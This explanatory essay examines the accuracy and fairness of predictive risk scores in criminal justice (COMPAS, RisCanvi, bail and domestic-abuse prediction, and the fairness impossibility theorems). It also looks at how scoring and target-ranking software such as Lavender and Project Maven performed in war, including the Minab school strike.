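In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of volunteers from an online job site. They used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its investigation of racial bias in COMPAS. Each volunteer read short descriptions of 50 defendants, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and guessed whether each person would be arrested again within two years. After each guess, they learned whether they were right.

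The median volunteer was right 64% of the time. Twenty volunteers judged each defendant, and their majority answer was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then fitted a formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions, and it was also right 67% of the time. Predicting no new arrest for every defendant in the county's data would have been right about 55% of the time.

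The two-input formula is the more damaging result for COMPAS as a product, since any court could work it out on paper and show it to the defendant. The volunteers' result is weaker evidence about judges than it seems. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. They then changed the conditions, and in three other datasets the algorithms beat the volunteers. The gap was widest when the volunteers weren't told whether their last answer was right. In some of these comparisons the tools were close to 90% accurate and the volunteers about 60%.

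People who get immediate feedback on their guesses learn the base rate. After 50 answers, a volunteer in the Broward study knew that a little under half the defendants were arrested again. A judge who releases someone may never hear what happened, and certainly not within seconds. Without feedback, people predict a rare outcome far too often, while a model fitted to past cases has the base rate built in. This alone can explain some of the gap between 60% and 90%, because a tool that hardly ever predicts a rare event will be right most of the time. But Lin and colleagues also found that algorithms gained more than people did from a fuller set of facts about each defendant. Volunteers matched COMPAS when they had a short description of each defendant, a common outcome to predict and a running tally of their mistakes, but judges in court have few of these advantages.

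### When equally accurate models disagree

If a two-input formula and a commercial product are about equally accurate, a court has no statistical reason to prefer either, but they may rate the same defendant differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For example, two models might each be right about seven out of ten people. If they are wrong about the same three people, they agree on all ten, but if they have no errors in common, they disagree on six. The prediction for those six depends on which model the developers happened to choose.

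Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much this matters for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi draws on 43 facts about a prisoner, and staff consult its result when advising on parole and prison conditions. The label is stricter than an arrest, because a person counts as a recidivist only if they commit a new crime within five years of release and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn these legal rules into a program, which they applied to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They fitted new models to the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison.

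The new models are simple points systems like the PSA. The researchers required that a worse record never lower the score and that progress in prison never raise it. They then found 78 models that performed within one percentage point of their best one on the training data and spread their errors about as evenly across groups of age, sex and nationality. The points differed a good deal from model to model.

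How far could 78 such models disagree in the worst case? If r of K models are wrong about a person, then r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo show that agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over everyone, which gives the bound

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. The new points systems were wrong about roughly 35% of the 2019 releases. If each of the 78 models has that error rate, μ is 27.3 and two models could agree as little as 54% of the time.

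Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the prisoners, because they mostly made the same mistakes. The models disagreed about the other 30% or so, most of whom had scores close to the threshold. A typical split in this group would be about 64 models to 14.

The 78 models disagreed much less than they could have, but they still disagreed about almost one prisoner in three. The share might be higher elsewhere, because earlier studies of the COMPAS data often found substantial disagreement, and the Catalan models had to meet extra conditions that may have made them more alike. The search also did not find every acceptable model, so another one might have given a different prediction for a prisoner about whom all 78 agreed.

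Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Their results for the 2019 releases show the cost:

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used now | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New points system (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Boosted trees (average of ten) | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
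| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy in the table mainly because it predicts that almost nobody will return to prison, and it misses five in six of those who do. In the middle two rows, boosted trees had no real advantage over a points system that a prisoner could check by hand.

The lowest-score rule wrongly flags far fewer people than a single new model, but it misses almost twice as many who later return to prison. Part of its success may be specific to how the researchers had to build their training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, they could include people who had already returned to prison but not those who had stayed out, because five years had not yet passed. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, and always picking the lowest score corrects for that. Singh and Castillo reply that any tool trained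 on recent releases will have the same gap in its data.

### Judges and police officers without a score

Critics often describe the errors of risk scores without comparing them with human errors. Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail in New York City, where judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They trained boosted trees on past cases to predict missed hearings, then compared the software's ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions.

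The researchers got around the problem of selective labels by comparing lenient and strict judges, who were assigned cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The software can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can count those ten as jailed. The other 80 were all really released, so the records show how many of them missed court. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the software chose better than the strict judge.

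The software did better than the judges on this test. To estimate the full gain, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Under that assumption, following the software would have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed hearings. The judges' clearest mistakes involved the 1% of defendants whom the software rated riskiest. They released almost half of this group, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

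This is a simulation in which judges follow the ranking, which they don't have to do. The larger figures also depend on the assumption that judges saw nothing important in the courtroom that was missing from the records. The comparison with lenient judges depends less on that assumption and supports the same conclusion.

Police predictions of domestic abuse are weaker still. In England and Wales, an officer called to an incident asks the victim 28 standard questions and then rates the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. A high rating brings protective services. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger 2024) covers about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019, all between a man and a woman who were current or former partners. The outcome measured was another call to the police within a year over serious violence or a sexual offence.

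The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Officers did not give a high rating in 89% of the cases where serious abuse followed. If the AUC was calculated from the high rating alone, these figures imply that officers gave that rating in about 8% of the cases where serious abuse did not follow, compared with 11% where it did.

A random forest using the same 28 answers reached an AUC of up to 0.60, and one using police records reached 0.64. Adding the answers to the records made little difference, which Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had also found in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*. The researchers weighted a missed case 5 to 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, so the models flagged many more cases than the officers did. This makes it unfair to compare the models' false negative rate, which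 fell as low as 24%, with the officers' 89%. The AUC is a fairer comparison and shows a modest gain.

Officers' predictions may be better than they appear, because if a high rating brings help and the help prevents an attack, a correct prediction will look like a false positive. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) developed a way to adjust for this and still found performance to be low, in some cases worse than chance. They blame habits of thought and what they call a flawed questionnaire. The habits may be those seen in the earlier Manchester results, where officers gave too much weight to striking facts such as an injury or a threat to kill, and overlooked drink and drug problems as warning signs, though these come up in nearly 40% of incidents. The officers had also had little training or feedback. The better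 ones picked up useful information that the questionnaire leaves out, which a model using only the answers would lack. Weaker officers became less accurate when they used the same kind of information.

### What better models will not fix

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to predictive optimization as a whole in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that some of its faults are built in, so improving the model will not remove them. Developers usually justify the practice by its accuracy.

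One of these faults is that much of a person's future can't be predicted from the data. Suppose 100 people have identical records and police will arrest 40 of them again. Any model that uses only those records must give all 100 the same score, so however it is fitted, it can be right about at most 60 of them. More data may distinguish some of them, but some events that affect the outcome, such as losing a job or running into an old friend, happen after the score is made.

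A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to make predictions about individuals much more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The 160 teams received thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families and were asked to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in two outcomes and about 5% in the other four, and were only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs. Results in criminal justice are similar. In Broward County, COMPAS, a crowd of volunteers and a two-input formula were each correct about two-thirds of the time, and in Catalonia, boosted trees were no more accurate than a points system. Richer records could still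 improve accuracy, as they did for Lin and colleagues.

Defenders of the scores reply that judges and officers face the same limits and usually predict less accurately. If a court stops using its scoring tool, the judge still has to decide whom to release, and will make the prediction privately, less consistently and with no record of the error rate. Where a decision has to depend on risk, the evidence from New York and Manchester favours at least consulting a model. Grogger goes further and argues that algorithms should replace officers' judgement, because both will make tragic mistakes and the aim should be to make as few as possible.

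That reply addresses only the complaint about accuracy, and only where the alternative is another prediction. A score can be more accurate than an officer who is close to guessing and still not be accurate enough to justify locking someone up. Even with the lowest-score rule in Catalonia, about half of the people flagged did not return to prison. A county could accept that error rate for text-message reminders and reject it for detention. Comparing the scores with judges can't determine which error rate is acceptable for each use.

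Comparing scores with human judgment also doesn't show whether acting on them helps. Wang and colleagues stress that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In Manchester, for example, Grogger reports that the protective services triggered by a high rating had no detectable effect on later violence, and found no group of cases in which they worked notably better. Bringing criminal charges, by contrast, appeared to reduce serious repeat abuse by about 40%. Neither the services nor the charges were assigned at random, so these estimates come from comparing similar cases. If these estimates are right, using even a perfect risk score to assign the services would have protected hardly any victims.

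A former official described the Border Patrol's flagging programme to Tau and Burke as a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to form on the road. Nobody can check whether it is more accurate than those hunches, because the agency has not published the number of stops and finds under either method.

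## Can a score treat racial groups equally?

COMPAS is about as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones, but when it is wrong, it tends to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white ones. In 2016 ProPublica called this racial bias. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS (now Equivant), replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The figures supported both claims, and the dispute led several researchers to prove that a score can rarely be fair in both senses.

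### The Broward County figures

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had errors. The reporters counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. They treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

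| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag white people far more often than Black people.

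*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested over thefts worth about $80 each. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, scored 8 and faced no new charges in the next two years. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. Two selected cases prove little, but the reporters also found that among defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and the same later outcome, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more.

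Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was correct about 60% of the time for both races, so a judge could read it the same way for either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) tested this claim and ProPublica's at every possible threshold. The scores were roughly calibrated for each race, and precision was similar at any threshold of 5 or above, but the error rates were unequal at every threshold. When ProPublica's reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10, false positives were three times as common for Black defendants as for white ones, so the gap did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics had objected to.

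These measures are easy to mix up. In ProPublica's data, white defendants who had a new arrest were more likely than Black defendants who had one to have been rated low risk. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, from December 2016, instead states that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similar scores. This contradicts the reporters' own counts, where 29% of white defendants rated low risk had a new arrest, compared with 35% of Black defendants rated low risk.

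In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) also found a mistake in the data. ProPublica required two full years of follow-up only for people who were not rearrested, so it included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But precision falls with the base rate, from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay the same, so almost half of the flags were wrong. On the corrected figures, predicting that no one would be rearrested would be right 64% of the time, about as often as COMPAS.

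### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that one formula ties the disputed measures together:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is precision and FNR is the false negative rate. The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so a precision of 0.7 means three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

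Suppose a score has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people with the outcome in each group. But among people without the outcome, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

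A developer can make the false positive rates match only by giving up something else. Wrongly flagging 210 people in group B would raise that group's false positive rate to 30%, but only half of the flags in the group would be correct. The developer could instead lower group A's rate to 13% by flagging fewer people there. With the same precision, the score would then catch only 150 of the 500 people in group A with the outcome and miss the other 70%.

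The size of the problem depends on the gap between the base rates. If group B's base rate were 45%, its false positive rate would be 25%, close to group A's 30%. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% and 39%, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that does not depend on a threshold. They asked when a score can meet three conditions at once:

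- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. That average is also (1 − p)x + py, where x is the average score of people without the predicted outcome and y is the average score of people with it. Setting the two equal gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), so x and y determine the base rate. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, for instance, the base rate must be 50%. Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate. The only exception is when y = 1, in which case x must be 0 and the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly.

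A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Equal base rates don't guarantee that a score meets them, though a useless score that gives everyone the same number would. A score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also covers estimates made by people, so it would still apply if a court went back to judges' own predictions.

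The same pattern appears in newer models. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, fitted four models to public data from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. (The paper reports 250,000 records, but its tables add up to 25,750.) Among people who did not reoffend, the models flagged Black people 4 to 9 percentage points more often than white people. Precision differed by less than 2 points. Only the most accurate model, which used boosted trees, passed a test of calibration by race, and its false positive rates still differed by 5 points.

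To separate real gaps from chance ones, Joshi split the data into 250 parts, tested a model on each part after fitting it to the rest, and compared the results for the two races. Almost every gap was statistically significant by this method, even a gap of 0.7 points in the overall accuracy of the boosted trees. By a standard calculation, however, a gap that small could easily arise by chance among 25,750 people, while gaps of 4 to 9 points could not.

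The direction of the bias also depended on the test. When Joshi matched each Black person with the white person whose record was most similar, the models mostly treated the Black person worse. When Joshi changed only the recorded race, two of the four models gave the same person a slightly more favorable prediction as Black than as white, and the other two showed no clear difference.

### What equal error rates would cost

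Unequal false positive rates do the most harm when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considered a policy with one penalty for flagged people and a lighter one for everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant release, Black defendants in Broward with no new arrest would have served 5.4 months on average, and white ones 2.8. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova found that the gap in false positives persisted even among people charged with a misdemeanour who had few earlier offences. Where a flag brings help instead of punishment, the group with more false positives receives more of it.

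Chouldechova also reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. ProPublica reported that precision then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A higher threshold for Black defendants would have this effect.

ProPublica's counts suggest that COMPAS would have wrongly flagged roughly 420 Black defendants instead of 805 if their error rates had matched those of white defendants. But it would have missed about 910 Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 532. Overall accuracy would hardly have changed, so the change would have done almost no net harm if a wrong flag and a missed rearrest are equally bad. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad, in which case the net harm would have been large.

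In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai tested two ways of making a model treat racial groups equally. They used the Broward data, corrected for the mistake Barenstein had found. One rule, demographic parity, requires a model to flag the same share of each group. It lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. The model came close to parity by flagging almost nobody. It flagged 14 of the 621 Black defendants in the test, down from 218, and missed 250 of the 262 who were arrested again.

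The other rule, equalized odds, requires equal false positive and false negative rates. It reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 69.2% for Black defendants and rose from 80.4% to 81.7% for everyone else. The paper's table of individual errors implies an even smaller loss for Black defendants, with 463 of 621 predictions correct before the change and 461 after it. The model wrongly flagged 27 Black defendants instead of 96, but it missed 133 who had a new arrest instead of 62. Its error rates were still unequal, as it missed 51% of the Black defendants with a new arrest and 72% of the other defendants who had one.

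A developer may be able to narrow the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy by searching among models that are about equally accurate. The search that found 78 points systems in Catalonia required similar accuracy and fairly even errors across groups. The impossibility results rule out equality on every measure at once, but a developer can still narrow a particular gap.

### Arrests and the true base rates

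Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that even the losses they measured are overstated, because the models are judged against arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the "missed" rearrests reflect policing rather than danger. Lowering Black defendants' scores by about enough to correct for this would then not reduce public safety. They cite a survey-based comparison in which Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of users of illegal drugs.

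It is hard to know how much to correct, and the paper acknowledges that a rule could overcorrect. In its test data, 42% of Black defendants and 29% of other defendants had a new arrest. If the two groups offended equally often, police would have to be about one and a half times as likely to arrest a Black defendant who offended as another defendant who did. That is plausible for drug offences, but for robbery, the data from 16 states described earlier show a lower arrest rate when the offender is Black. The same correction could therefore remove an error from a score for drug offences and add one to a score for robbery.

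The theorem applies only to the outcome that the label records, such as arrests. If the groups' true rates of offending were equal, a score could in principle be fair in all three ways when measured against offending but not when measured against arrests. Nobody could confirm this, because no one can observe all offences.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also claims, on weaker evidence, that common models worsen the bias in their data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the original COMPAS data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a regression fitted to those data. But the regression only imitated COMPAS, so the comparison doesn't show that COMPAS itself exaggerates the bias in arrest records. The gap between groups also normally widens somewhat when a model turns estimates into yes-or-no predictions. For example, if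 60% of a group have high scores, a model with little other information about them will predict a high score for everyone in the group.

The paper also estimates that Black people receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. It describes this estimate as controlling for criminal history, but its table of variables lists no earlier arrests or convictions, so differences in people's records could explain some of the gap.

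### Choosing a kind of fairness

In The Washington Post (2016), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues traced the dispute to the ethical question of what makes an algorithm fair. Each measure of fairness reflects the concerns of a different person in the courtroom.

A judge needs to know what a score means. If a 7 meant a 60% risk of reoffending for one race and 45% for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give this as the reason to calibrate scores within each group. A defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and has done nothing to deserve a higher chance than a similar person of another race. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped to develop the equal-error definition of fairness, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying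 the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

Equal false positive rates can mislead, though, because a group's rate depends on who is in the group, and harsher policing can lower the rate. Suppose police begin to arrest 500 more people from group A for trivial offences, and the score correctly rates them all as low risk. The group's false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, even though the score treats nobody better than before and 500 more people have an arrest record.

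A score can be calibrated by race but not by other groupings, such as sex. In Broward, 61.2% of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Such a version could make a high score mean the same for both sexes, but only by scoring men and women differently. Matching the error rates of Black and white defendants raises the same problem, apart from the question of whether the law permits it. "You would have to treat people differently," Chouldechova told ProPublica.

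### What outsiders could and could not check

Researchers could compare error rates, precision and calibration without the secret COMPAS formula because these checks require only each person's score, race and later arrests. ProPublica chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and it published the data it collected. Chouldechova, Kleinberg and his co-authors, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai all used those data. Barenstein was also able to find the reporters' mistake because the data were public.

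Until then, there had been little independent evidence. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools and found that most had been tested in only one or two US studies, often by the people who had developed them. Desmarais could find no substantial set of US studies on racial bias, and told ProPublica that "the data do not exist." In 2014 the attorney general, Eric Holder, asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the question, but it did not.

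Researchers need the secret formula more to explain a racial gap than to detect one. Just before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but it withheld the calculations. With the full formula, a researcher could leave out employment, recalculate every score and see how much the racial gap narrowed. Otherwise, researchers can only build an imitation, which may score people differently. Joshi had full access to four models, but they were built for the study, so their results do not show how any particular court's tool performs.

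Broward County officials had access to the records, but in December 2016 they told ProPublica that they had changed nothing about how they used the scores.

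## How are scores and ranked targets used in war, and what is known about their errors?

Armies use software to score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, to detect objects such as vehicles in drone or satellite images, and to combine intelligence into a ranked list of proposed targets. News reports often group all three together as "AI targeting", but they fail in different ways, so an accuracy figure for one is of little use in judging the others.

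| Job | Example | Output | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Lavender (Israel) | A number for each person | A civilian rated as a fighter |
| Detecting objects | Project Maven's image algorithms (US) | A mark on a vehicle in a video | A farm truck marked as a military one |
| Assembling and ranking targets | Maven Smart System (US) | A list of places to strike | A building that changed use years ago |

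### Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. They said Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

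According to the officers, developers trained the software on data about people the army already considered members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software then searched the rest of the population for people with similar data. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200, published under a pen name, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of useful clues include sharing a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

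One officer said the training data labelled employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry as militants, including civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such data will tend to give high scores to other people who live and communicate like civil defence workers. The officers also described mistaken identity, such as when someone had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

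Early in the war, +972 Magazine reported, the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number of people marked depended on the score threshold, and one officer said that number changed all the time. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. This check would not detect a man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

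The Israeli army denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must check independently whether each target is lawful. The army and the six officers disagree about whether a machine or an analyst first judged a person to be a probable militant. Six officers' accounts are stronger evidence than one, but nobody outside the army has been able to examine the scores.

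### Two readings of the 90% figure

According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected, and found that it was right about 90% of the time.

If the figure is precision, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Precision is the more natural reading, because the staff reportedly checked people whom Lavender had already selected. With a sample of 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of wrong names could be between roughly 2,500 and 5,000.

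"90% accurate" could also mean that the software correctly classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else. How many of the flagged names are wrong then depends on the base rate, the share of militants among the people scored. Suppose the army scored 250,000 people, of whom 15,000 (6%) were militants. Lavender would flag 13,500 militants and 23,500 other people. That also makes a list of 37,000, but 64% of the names on it would be wrong.

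Lavender cannot have wrongly flagged 10% of all non-militants in Gaza. If 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants (1.3%), flagging 90% of them and 10% of everyone else would have produced a list of 27,000 militants and 227,000 other people, nearly seven times as long as the reported list of 37,000. Either the army had narrowed the pool first, or Lavender wrongly flagged far fewer than 10% of non-militants. If it scored everyone and 90% of the people it flagged were militants, its false positive rate would be only about 0.16%, but it would still have wrongly flagged 3,700 people.

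Precision also changes with the threshold. Suppose a list of 27,000 names is 90% correct, and the army lowers the threshold to add 10,000 more, of which only 60% are correct. The number of wrong names rises from 2,700 to 6,700, and precision falls from 90% to 82%. A single check early in the war would not detect this change.

As Abraham described the check, staff judged whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is different from whether they were lawful targets. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so even in a sound check, staff could have counted a police officer or a clerk as a correct result. Staff would also have relied partly on the army's own intelligence files, which may contain errors that the software learned from.

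The number of people Lavender wrongly marked is not an estimate of civilian deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a real militant could kill his family. The Conversation distinguishes Lavender from two other reported Israeli systems. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when a person marked by Lavender returns home. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. If that is true, this rule could affect the number of civilian deaths more than Lavender's error rate does.

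### How Maven finds and ranks targets

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, does the two other jobs. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. Image algorithms, trained on large amounts of drone footage and other imagery, detect people, vehicles and other objects. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, displays these detections with information from satellites, radar and written reports.

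Staff use Maven's combined picture to propose and rank targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials said the system identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons. A human formally approves each strike, so Maven is a decision-support system. How it weighs one target against another is not public.

The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That support could have ranged from finding a target that no analyst had noticed to only displaying an old file. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude was built into the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

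*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Such comparisons of detection by software and by people are rare. The software may have improved since then, and these percentages don't measure how often it marks something that isn't there.

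Software that is worse than people on average can still detect things that tired or busy people miss. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, most surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven flagged a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that the strike had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

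Shabibi takes this account of Maven's role from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The software had correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but a higher detection rate would not have helped determine whether its occupants were a threat.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which relies on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it. Despite that title, the officials named several causes, most of them human:

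1. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
2. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.
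3. On the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site.
4. After an order for an extensive attack, staff had far less time than in earlier wars to check targets. With Maven, they prepared in minutes target lists that had previously taken hours.
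5. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab.

Before the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a school that anyone could have looked up.

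Counts of the dead differ. Iranian authorities put the total at 168. According to Amnesty International (2026), the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Four days later the authorities published pictures of 119 children. Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in a record updated in October. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that there was still no complete list of the dead and that it was still uncertain how many munitions had hit the school.

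A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, since a planner using the old database would have aimed at the building believing it was military. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It counted 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

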